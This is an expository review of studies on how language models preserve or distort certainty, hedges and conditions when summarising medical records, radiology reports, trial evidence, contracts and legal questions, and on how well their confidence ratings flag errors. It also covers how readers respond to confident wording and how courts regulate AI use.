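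The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of the 385 pairs compared. Two summaries can select different facts without either being wrong, but a doctor normally sees one version and can't know what another would have included. Almost all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, while 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. Doctors were somewhat more positive about the chart summaries in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, marking 133 of 208 as good and 75 as bad.

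#### Where lost doubt fits in

We can learn little about lost hedges from these error rates. The San Francisco researchers sorted errors in emergency summaries into inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. If a summary turned "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", one reviewer might call it an inaccuracy, another might call it an omission, and a third might let it pass. Ratings for accuracy and completeness have the same problem. Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty more directly by comparing X-ray reports. Models changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of matched sentences, but the comparison did not involve whole patient records.

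A model can also add certainty by supplying a reason that nobody recorded. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* includes a simulated patient with diabetes whose doctor had raised the dose of metformin. An AI summary described this as a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the first one, and the blood test that would show whether control was worsening had not yet been done. Because the dose increase was real and the explanation plausible, a reader would have to check the record to notice the error. The next doctor might think the disease was progressing. Clinicians found 11 errors in the AI summaries and classified only this one as a hallucination.

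### What doctors catch when they edit a draft

Hospitals usually treat an AI summary as a draft for a doctor to edit and sign, so what the next doctor reads depends on which errors the first one notices.

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial at one children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, drawing on a preprint. Researchers assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of these drafts. The table shows how the doctors dealt with two types of error.

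| Error in the AI draft | Number found | Corrected or removed by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who knows the patient will probably find an unsupported addition strange. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because the abbreviation does appear in the notes. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, and a busy doctor who sees "MS" in the notes could take any of these as confirmed. This is the same fault as reading "increase 100 mg" as "increase to 100 mg", because in both cases the summary doesn't show that the notes were ambiguous.

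The headline that doctors miss AI errors is therefore accurate, but the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This offers only limited reassurance, because even if one in 20 AI-assisted records contained a serious error, a trial with 58 of them would have a 5% chance of finding none. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

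More experienced doctors may be better at catching details that an AI invents. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One passage and six doctors are too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would matter because junior doctors often write discharge summaries.

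The same audit found six omissions. When the six doctors wrote notes for those cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item, and the researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical. But the other 15 notes included the item, which suggests that some doctors thought it worth recording. Omissions are harder to catch than invented text because, as *For the record* points out in a review of voice-based documentation tools, the editor has to recognise that something is absent. A doctor can do this from memory for a patient seen an hour ago, but much less easily for one whose three-week stay involved several teams.

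A good draft can also leave more errors in the final text than a doctor working alone would make. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors in training edited summaries of hospital stays written by AI and by doctors. The AI summaries were 25% longer but needed over 20% fewer edits. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions equal in overall quality and the AI-based ones more complete, but they also found slightly more invented or garbled content in the AI-based ones, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of it was minor, such as events in the wrong order. The researchers call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

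Counting edits doesn't measure how carefully doctors check AI drafts. Nadalini et al. (2026) followed 25 residents and physician assistants who generated 379 AI drafts over nine weeks at a Dutch hospital. The users copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify AI content in only 29.1% of the final letters, so much of the text evidently changed or disappeared before the letters went out. Neither figure distinguishes corrected errors from changes in style. Telling them apart requires comparing the unedited draft, the final letter and the record, as researchers did in the children's trial.

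Clinicians' impressions of the tools are not a good substitute for measuring their performance. In a pilot that TechTarget covered, more than 65% of clinicians believed AI drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

### Explanations of radiology reports

Patients can often read their own radiology reports online before a doctor has explained them, and many want help. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested how well models answer patients' questions and whether the models' confidence ratings reveal which answers are wrong. The study used 200 reports from a Boston hospital and ten generated questions about each, from the meaning of a term to how certain a diagnosis was. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered each question twice, once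 with the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added. The models rated their confidence in each of the 12,000 answers from 1 to 10.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer as accurate, as incomplete or ambiguous, or as seriously wrong. In the table, "inadequate" covers the last two grades.

| Model | Most common confidence rating | Inadequate answers, overall | Inadequate answers among those rated 8 or more | Seriously wrong answers rated 8 or more |
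|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 (84.0% of answers) | 16.1% | 16.1% | 106 of 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 (70.9%) | 6.2% | 5.9% | 16 of 26 |
| Grok 4 | 10 (69.2%) | 5.1% | 5.0% | 7 of 7 |

The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The middle columns show what this means for a patient. Of all GPT-4o mini's answers, 16.1% were inadequate, and the share was the same among answers it rated 8 or higher, so a high rating gave no extra reassurance. Across the three models, 129 of the 146 seriously wrong answers (88%) had a rating of at least 8. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 131, which doesn't match its own breakdown.)

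Nearly all the answers had high ratings, whether right or wrong, so the 88% figure is less bad than it sounds. The few low ratings were somewhat informative. The published rates imply that Claude rated only about 3% of its answers below 8, yet those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Having a radiologist check only those answers would have found these 10 errors but missed the other 16. The same rule would have found none of Grok's serious errors.

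The researchers call this a calibration deficit, but their correlation measures something closer to discrimination. If we read GPT-4o mini's usual 9 out of 10 as 90%, it was only about six points above the model's accuracy of 83.9%, which makes it a reasonable rough estimate of how often the model is right. But the rating hardly changed from one answer to the next, so a patient couldn't use it to tell which answer to doubt.

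The models were least accurate when the answer depended on judgement. They explained terminology accurately in 98.1% of answers, but only 82.3% of their answers about diagnostic confidence were accurate. A patient who asks how sure the radiologist is needs the report's hedges explained. Grok answered 92.0% of these questions accurately. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, answered 62.3% accurately, its lowest score on any type of question. Its most common fault was leaving something out.

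Models also sometimes replaced a report's findings with what is usual for such a patient. One report on an 87-year-old found "no relevant change". A model that also received the patient's age described a rib fracture and called it a particular concern at 87. Elderly people who fall often break ribs, but the report had not confirmed a fracture. Overall, adding personal details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

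The automatic marking is fairly reliable. Radiologists scored 1,200 of the answers themselves, and the automatic marks matched their final verdict 90.5% of the time. When the two disagreed at first, however, the radiologists saw Gemini's reasoning before settling on a verdict and usually adopted it, so the agreement is not fully independent. The questions were generated by software imitating patients, although radiologists reviewed them.

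All three models are also out of date. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok and Claude made far fewer errors than GPT-4o mini, so current models probably make fewer still. But they may not be better at rating their own answers, since Grok was the most accurate of the three and still gave its serious errors the highest ratings.

GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in this radiology test, also wrote the discharge summaries that beat doctors' in London. These results don't conflict, because the tests used different standards. The London reviewers judged whether a summary was good enough to sign after small changes, and they compared it with the work of hurried colleagues. The radiology test required an accurate and complete answer to a particular question, with no doctor to correct it.

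### Research evidence and the GRADE scale

A summary of trials has to convey how strong the evidence is, and medicine has a standard vocabulary for this. In the GRADE system, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, such as deaths or days in hospital, and each rating has its own wording. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high certainty. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were badly run, if their results conflict or are imprecise, if they studied different patients or treatments from those in question, or if unfavourable studies seem to be missing.

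| Certainty | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces deaths" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate | "may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

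In a GRADE statement, "probably" and "may" each stand for a certainty rating that reviewers reached after examining the trials, whereas in ordinary prose people interpret these words differently. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, with a pooled result of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Suppose the reviewers had rated this as moderate certainty and written "Corticosteroids probably reduce deaths". A model that drops "probably" in effect raises the rating to high. If the rating was low, changing "may reduce" to "reduces" raises it by two levels. The number of deaths is the same in each version, so someone who checks only the figures will miss the change.

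Changing "may reduce deaths" to "reduces deaths" in a summary can affect treatment. Panels that write medical guidelines usually make a strong recommendation only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, they more often "suggest" a treatment than "recommend" it. A doctor who reads "reduces deaths" may offer the drug to everyone who qualifies, whereas "may reduce deaths" gives the doctor more reason to discuss side effects and costs with the patient first.

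A model can also distort a GRADE statement without deleting anything. "Appears to reduce" has no fixed place on the scale, so a reader can't tell whether it replaced "probably" or "may". In "probably reduces slightly", "probably" expresses certainty and "slightly" expresses the size of the effect, so the statement needs both words. The very low rating is the easiest to misread. "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect on deaths" means that it is unknown whether the drug affects deaths. A summary that changes this to "the drug does not reduce deaths" makes a claim that the trials did not establish. By contrast, "probably makes little or no difference" means that there is moderate certainty that the drug has little or no effect.

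Belem and colleagues found that models often make tentative scientific findings sound firmer. A GRADE statement should be easier to preserve than an ordinary hedge, because the reviewers have already judged the certainty and the model only has to copy a phrase. The fixed wording also makes errors easy to find, since a reader can search the source and the summary for "probably" and "may".

#### Choosing the studies

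Before rating the evidence, reviewers typically read thousands of titles and abstracts and discard those that don't fit the question. If a model does this screening and wrongly discards a trial that found no benefit, a later summary may faithfully report "reduces deaths" from the remaining trials, and comparing the summary with those trials would not reveal the mistake.

The OLIVER screening study showed that the models that find the most relevant studies can be the worst calibrated. A model's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which abstracts it can reject on its own and which it should pass to a person.

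A model that screens abstracts for a review can be well calibrated and still miss every relevant study, because relevant studies are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 abstracts are relevant, and a model rejects all 1,000 with 98% confidence. It is right about 980 of them, so its calibration is perfect, but it has rejected every study the review needed. A person can use the model's confidence to find those 20 only if it is sufficiently lower for them than for the rest.

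### Confidence on medical exam questions

The most favourable figures in recent tests of language models' confidence in medicine come from exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical subjects. After answering each question, the model was shown its answer and rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The table shows averages across the subjects.

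| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

All the 2025 models were better calibrated than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although GPT-5 nano was slightly less accurate. The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5, for example, ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Some of the remaining calibration error is probably noise, because each subject had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 89% confidence would show an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.025 on 100 questions.

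ECE gives only the size of the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a hospital would also need to know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, but a model that states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has the same ECE and is wrong only once in 20.

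Calibration varied by subject. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues think social and preventive medicine may have more disputable answers, which would make it the better guide to calibration on uncertain evidence. But accuracy was also lowest in that subject, and they did not control for difficulty, so its questions may just have been harder.

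Even a perfect score on such a test would be weak evidence about summaries. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of options, one of which is right. A summariser has to find the relevant facts in a record that may run to hundreds of pages, and those facts may conflict. On an exam, the confidence rating is the chance that the answer is medically true, but a summariser also needs to rate whether its text matches the record. Exam questions don't test whether a model keeps qualifiers such as "probably", because the correct option has to be correct without qualification. They don't test for omissions either, since the model only has to choose a letter.

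The summaries in the seven-hospital study also averaged about 60 facts each. If a model were right about 95% of such facts, each summary would contain three errors on average, and good calibration alone would not be enough for the doctor to identify them. Boie and colleagues report accuracy and ECE but no measure of discrimination, so their results can't show whether the newer models' ratings would help. They acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may not reflect open-ended clinical reasoning or real diagnosis.

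## Summaries and review of legal documents

Like the GRADE scale, the law gives some qualifying words a fixed effect, and a summary that omits one can misstate the parties' obligations. Lawyers use language models to sort documents for lawsuits, check contracts and answer legal questions. The evidence is strongest for sorting, because lawyers can measure sorting errors by sampling the documents that the software rejected. There is much less evidence on summaries of contracts and judgments, especially on whether a model can identify which of its own summaries are wrong.

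### Words with legal force

A lawsuit usually begins with a document in which one side gives its version of events. Everything in it is an allegation, even where the word "alleged" does not appear. If it reads "The company knew that the brakes were faulty", a faithful summary has to add a qualifier, such as "the plaintiff alleges that the company knew". Without the qualifier, the summary presents one side's claim as fact, as happened with some of the opinions in Hagar and colleagues' test on the TikTok litigation.

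In most civil cases, the judge has to decide only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. But once the judge finds that a company knew something, the law treats that as settled for the case unless a higher court overturns it. A summary saying that the company "probably knew" would therefore be too tentative, even if the evidence only slightly favoured the plaintiff.

Judgments also contain passages that do not state the law. When several judges hear a case, the majority's decision on the legal question is the holding, which lower courts usually have to follow. A judge who disagrees may write a dissent, often in equally firm language. If a model presents a sentence from the dissent as the court's decision, its summary could state the opposite of the holding, even if it preserves the sentence's wording and certainty.

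Some legal words only look like hedges. "May" expresses doubt in an X-ray report, but in "The landlord may end the lease on two months' notice" it grants a power. Any measure of certainty distortion in contracts would have to allow for this.

#### One clause, two summaries

Suppose a software contract contains these clauses:

- Clause 4: "Subject to clause 9, the Supplier shall refund the Fee if the Customer cancels within 30 days."
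- Clause 9: "No refund is due once the Customer has activated the Software."

A faithful summary would be "The supplier must refund the fee if the customer cancels within 30 days, unless the customer has activated the software." If the summary stopped at "30 days", a customer who had activated the software and read only the summary would expect a refund that the supplier doesn't owe.

The misleading summary omits the opening words of clause 4, "Subject to clause 9". Those words give clause 9 priority, so the supplier owes no refund after activation. If clause 4 had begun "Notwithstanding clause 9", the supplier would owe the refund even after activation, but a summary that omitted the opening words would read the same. Because the summary invents nothing and drops no expression of doubt, a checker that compared it with clause 4 alone might pass it, and a model rating its own summary might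 be confident for the same reason.

Some systems give the model only extracts from a long contract. If the model receives clause 4, which is subject to an exception in clause 9, but not clause 9 itself, the summary can't describe the exception. It should include the words "subject to clause 9" so that the reader knows to look it up.

English lawyers head letters "subject to contract" to show that neither side is committed yet. If a summary includes "the parties agreed a price of £400,000" but omits that heading, readers could mistake a negotiation for a binding sale.

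### Finding the relevant documents

Before a trial, each side usually has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers call this disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A company may have millions of emails, so lawyers use software to pick out the relevant ones. Any later summary of the evidence can cover only the documents selected in this step.

Two measures describe how well it works:

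recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected

Nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so reviewers estimate it by reading a random sample of the documents they rejected. Suppose they find 4,000 relevant documents and reject 100,000. If 1% of the sample is relevant, they missed about 1,000, and recall (the share of relevant documents found) is about 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%.

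The size of the sample determines how far to trust that estimate. If 10 of 1,000 sampled documents are relevant, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts recall between 69% and 89%. If 50 of 5,000 are relevant, the range for recall narrows to 75% to 84%.

This method doesn't rely on the software's confidence scores. As in medical abstract screening, those scores can be well calibrated even if the software has rejected many relevant documents.

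#### A generative tool against older methods

In a case study for the law firm Redgrave, published in June 2026, Keeling and colleagues reported that Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, had a recall of 87.7%, compared with 64.4% for Relativity Assisted Learning, an older machine-learning tool from the same company. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found that the two figures measured different things.

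The test used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Junior reviewers marked every document as relevant or not. An expert independently marked a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant, and these judgements served as the answer key.

RAL's 64.4% recall counted only documents that RAL selected and the junior reviewers then approved, while aiR's 87.7% counted everything aiR selected, with no human filter. The junior reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so their filter would have limited any tool to about the same recall. Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the tools at the case study's cut-offs, once with the junior reviewers' filter and once without it.

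| Who makes the final decision | Recall, aiR (generative) | Recall, RAL (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

RAL does better in both rows, but the gaps amount to about three of the expert's 73 documents in the first and seven in the second. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the tools are comparable, and this sample doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

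To reach 97.2%, RAL selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, while the published figures imply that aiR selected about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman accept that a court would probably consider RAL's approach disproportionate if people had to review so many documents. For a firm that wants the tool to decide alone, aiR, the generative tool, looks better than the table suggests.

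However, they also tested S-CAL, an older type of machine learning that learned from 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched aiR and ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer, once the documents were in the right format. Cormack and Grossman devised S-CAL themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. Whatever the exact scores, S-CAL has the advantage of estimating recall and precision at every possible cut-off, so lawyers can choose how much to review. aiR offered two usable settings, with or without the documents it labelled "marginal", and no principled way to choose between them.

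#### Relevant according to whom?

The reviewers often disagreed about relevance. Cormack and Grossman measured their agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers marked as relevant divided by the number marked as relevant by at least one. The overlap between the expert and the junior reviewers was 0.32. Earlier studies found overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers, and of 0.60 to 0.81 when one expert judged the same documents twice. Recall of 80% therefore means that a search found 80% of the documents a particular reviewer would call relevant, and the figure for the same search could differ if another reviewer judged relevance.

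On its stricter setting, aiR had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, higher than the junior reviewers had. aiR may have judged relevance better than they did, or the person who wrote its instructions may have happened to share the expert's view of the case. One lawsuit and one set of instructions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The opioid litigation also attracted heavy press coverage, so the results may not carry over to a case that nobody has written about.

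#### Tools that state a probability

Some newer tools give a probability of relevance, but reviewers still need to sample because those probabilities can be too high. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool, Jev, whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities. Of the web-search passages that Jev scored above 0.9, human assessors judged only 66% relevant.

The researchers could correct much of this error with two numbers, a and b, which they fitted to 2,257 passages that people had already judged:

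p(new) = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the tool's original probability and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The correction keeps the passages in the same order but brings the probabilities closer to the true rates, and it also worked on a later collection. Using the corrected probabilities to choose how many results to keep for each search gave a better balance of recall and precision than always keeping ten, with a combined score of 0.638 against 0.506.

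A model's stated probabilities can help in choosing a cut-off, but only after people have judged a sample. A law firm would need to collect its own judgements, because web searches differ greatly from company emails.

### Checking statements against a contract

Checking a summary of a contract means deciding whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models on this task with 123 contracts and 17 standard statements per contract. All the models were small enough to run on fairly cheap computers. The researchers had in mind government inspectors, who review confidential documents and can't send them to an outside company.

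They compared the models with Span NLI BERT, an older and much smaller model trained on labelled contracts. They also tested whether the models tended to give their chosen label a higher probability when it was right. The table shows some of the results. "Partly" means this tendency held for only some labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Higher probability for right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Span NLI BERT (trained on contracts) | 86.9% | Not tested |
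| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | No |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79.3% | Partly |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76.0% | No |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 68.8% | Yes |
| Ministral-3 3B | 57.5% | No |

Even the weakest model scored above the 46.3% it would have got by always answering "supported", so it used some information from the contracts. But the best open model was wrong on almost one statement in five, and its label probabilities did not reliably show which ones. Only the two smallest Gemma models passed the probability test for all three labels.

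A likely reason is that the models wrote an explanation or reasoned at length before choosing a label. The earlier text has usually settled the answer by then, so the label's probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. The researchers did not test this. A "no" in the table means only that they found no consistent difference, which is harder to detect in a model that makes fewer errors. They did not ask the models to state a percentage, so the result applies only to token probabilities, not to self-reported confidence.

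The models did worst when the contract contradicted the statement. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, Gemma-4 26B scored 0.81 for supported statements and 0.44 for contradicted ones. The older model did even worse on contradicted statements. Contradictions were rare in the test, so a few mistakes had a large effect on the score, but they are the cases a checker most needs to catch. In the earlier example, "The customer can get a refund after activating the software" contradicts the contract, although the contract contains much of the same wording.

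The best model also depends on the type of document. On statements about wills in two US states, Qwen-3.6 35B did better than Gemma. An office that handles a different kind of document should therefore test the models on its own files before choosing one.

### Legal questions and case summaries

People also ask models what the law is without supplying any documents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The other 737 required written answers, which two judge models scored from 0 to 1 by comparing them with experts' answers. No model averaged more than 0.451 on these questions.

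The best model's low score doesn't mean it was wrong more than half the time, because the scoring also penalises true facts that are not in the expert's answer. Three-quarters of the score depends on how well the facts in the two answers match, and the remaining quarter on similarity. Suppose an expert's answer contains four facts, and a model gives all four and adds eight others that are also true. Its precision is 4/12 and its recall 4/4, which combine to a factual score of 0.5. With a similarity of 0.8, the total is 0.575 for an answer with no errors. The low scores also partly reflect real mistakes. In a separate check, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist.

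The judges also scored relevancy, meaning how directly an answer addressed the question, whether or not it was right.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Relevancy of written answers | Correctness of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.792 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 0.758 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | 0.742 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.2% | 0.824 | 0.340 |
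| Nova Lite 1.0 | 58.4% | 0.811 | 0.309 |

Across the 15 models, those whose answers seemed more relevant tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46). With so few models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence that relevance and correctness are negatively related. It also compares models' averages, so it doesn't show that a given model's most relevant answers are its least correct. But there is no sign that a more relevant answer is more likely to be correct, and a user without legal training has little else to judge it by.

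Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they can share a mistake, just as one model's samples can share a misreading. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

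Supplying documents helps, though perhaps not as much as vendors have claimed. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, two commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. Another American study found that models such as GPT-4 hallucinated on more than half of legal queries and were poor at recognising their own errors. Both studies tested older systems. In a more favourable study, 16 American law professors rated short answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the models' answers to those of other professors.

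#### What a test of case summaries would need

A model summarising a judgment is given the text, so it is more likely to leave out a condition or state the holding too broadly than to invent a ruling. Suppose a court holds an employer liable for harassment by a customer because the employer had ignored three written complaints. A summary saying that "employers are liable for harassment by customers" leaves out the ignored complaints, just as some summaries of medical trials left out the dose and the duration.

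Researchers could count omissions by checking each summary against a list of what it should contain, as Żurawicki and colleagues did for reviews of scientific papers. In their separate check, Manrique and colleagues used such a list for each expert answer, with some ideas marked as core. For a court judgment, the core ideas might be the facts found, the question decided, the holding and any dissent. Lawyers would also have to mark the status of each idea, since a summary can include an allegation but wrongly report it as a finding.

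No model in these tests had to summarise a judgment or contract and then rate its own summary. Cormack and Grossman studied how tools sort documents, Baratov and colleagues studied labels, and Manrique and colleagues studied answers from memory. The contract results give reason to doubt that a model's token probabilities would reveal when its summary had left out a condition, but they don't show whether its stated percentages would. To test how well models rate their own legal summaries, researchers would need to collect a confidence score for each claim, compare it with lawyers' assessments, and count omissions separately.

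### What courts allow

Court staff were using these tools well before most courts had rules for them. Manrique and colleagues cite a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of judges, lawyers and other court workers had used ChatGPT or similar tools for work. In Colombia, about a third of the 3,152 judicial employees surveyed had used AI.

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, published a second edition of its AI guidelines. The first edition, Felsky and Eltis's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), opened with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the Council's principles had shaped their judges' approach (*How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*). Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and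 digital evidence guidelines* that the first edition was meant to raise awareness of the risks, while the second encourages judges to use AI within set limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott had called the first edition a significant step but wanted it to be more practical and comprehensive. The new appendix seems to answer part of that criticism. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator whose organisation tracks court cases with invented citations, told Mach that the appendix usefully sets out which tasks judges should and shouldn't give to AI.

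The guidelines' approach to disclosure is more open to question. Under them, judges typically don't have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose using a law clerk or a spelling checker, but courts must be ready to explain how they evaluated their tools and how they oversee them. The comparison with a spelling checker is fair for editing but much weaker for a summary of evidence. If a judge relied on a summary that turned an allegation into a finding, the parties could not correct the error without knowing the summary existed. A clerk can make the same mistake, but the judge can ask the clerk what was in the file. The court's evaluation of its tools would therefore have to catch such errors, and a count of invented citations would miss them.

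Quebec's courts adopted stricter guidelines in September 2026, after *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. Lee (2026), a lawyer, explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that judges may use AI to revise or translate their own text and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to characterise or analyse facts, assess evidence or draft the reasons for a decision, and they should not use it when in doubt.

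A summary of evidence does not fit clearly under any one of these rules. A tool that lists the pages on which a witness mentions the brakes is finding information. One that writes "the witness confirmed that the company knew about the brakes" is characterising the evidence, perhaps wrongly. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the guidelines list prohibitions without advising judges on proper use. The objection has some merit here, because the rule for doubtful cases would exclude harmless summaries along with risky ones. But Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool yet, which makes caution easier to justify.

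England and Wales have been more open to AI summaries. Since December 2023, guidance for judges there has listed summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, with a warning to check the summary for accuracy. An October 2026 position statement, reported in the Scottish Legal News article *England*, allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions.

The Copyright Board of Canada has added AI-generated summaries to more than 528 decisions and licences on its public website, according to *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries*, a page by Lexum, which supplies the software. A licence gives permission on certain conditions, so a user who reads only a summary that omits one of them may misunderstand what the licence allows.

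## What readers believe after a confident summary

Someone reading a summary of a licence or an X-ray report can often judge the summary's reliability only by its wording. In experiments with general readers, firmer and longer wording made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. Hedges reduce that confidence but can also lead readers to reject correct claims.

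Studies should measure belief, trust and checking separately, because a reader can distrust a summary, come to believe its claims anyway and never open the source. Belief is what the reader takes to be true, and how firmly. Trust is how reliable the reader thinks the model or its text is. Checking means going back to the source.

### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence people inferred from their text. Internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen letter on multiple-choice questions, or the word "true" when it checked its own answer to a trivia question. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well internal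 confidence and participants' estimates each ranked right answers above wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were more likely to be right, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Readers also generally thought the models more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimate, because the researchers picked them from across the range of model confidence. As a result, only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and a reader who knew that the models usually did better could reasonably have expected more. But expecting too much of every answer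 doesn't explain why readers ranked the answers so poorly.

In a second experiment, the explanations said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in certainty or length. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. If readers treat summaries the same way, a longer summary may look more reliable even if it contains more errors.

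Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, p:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

They applied this rule afterwards, keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match it. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but no participant had used a system that worked this way.

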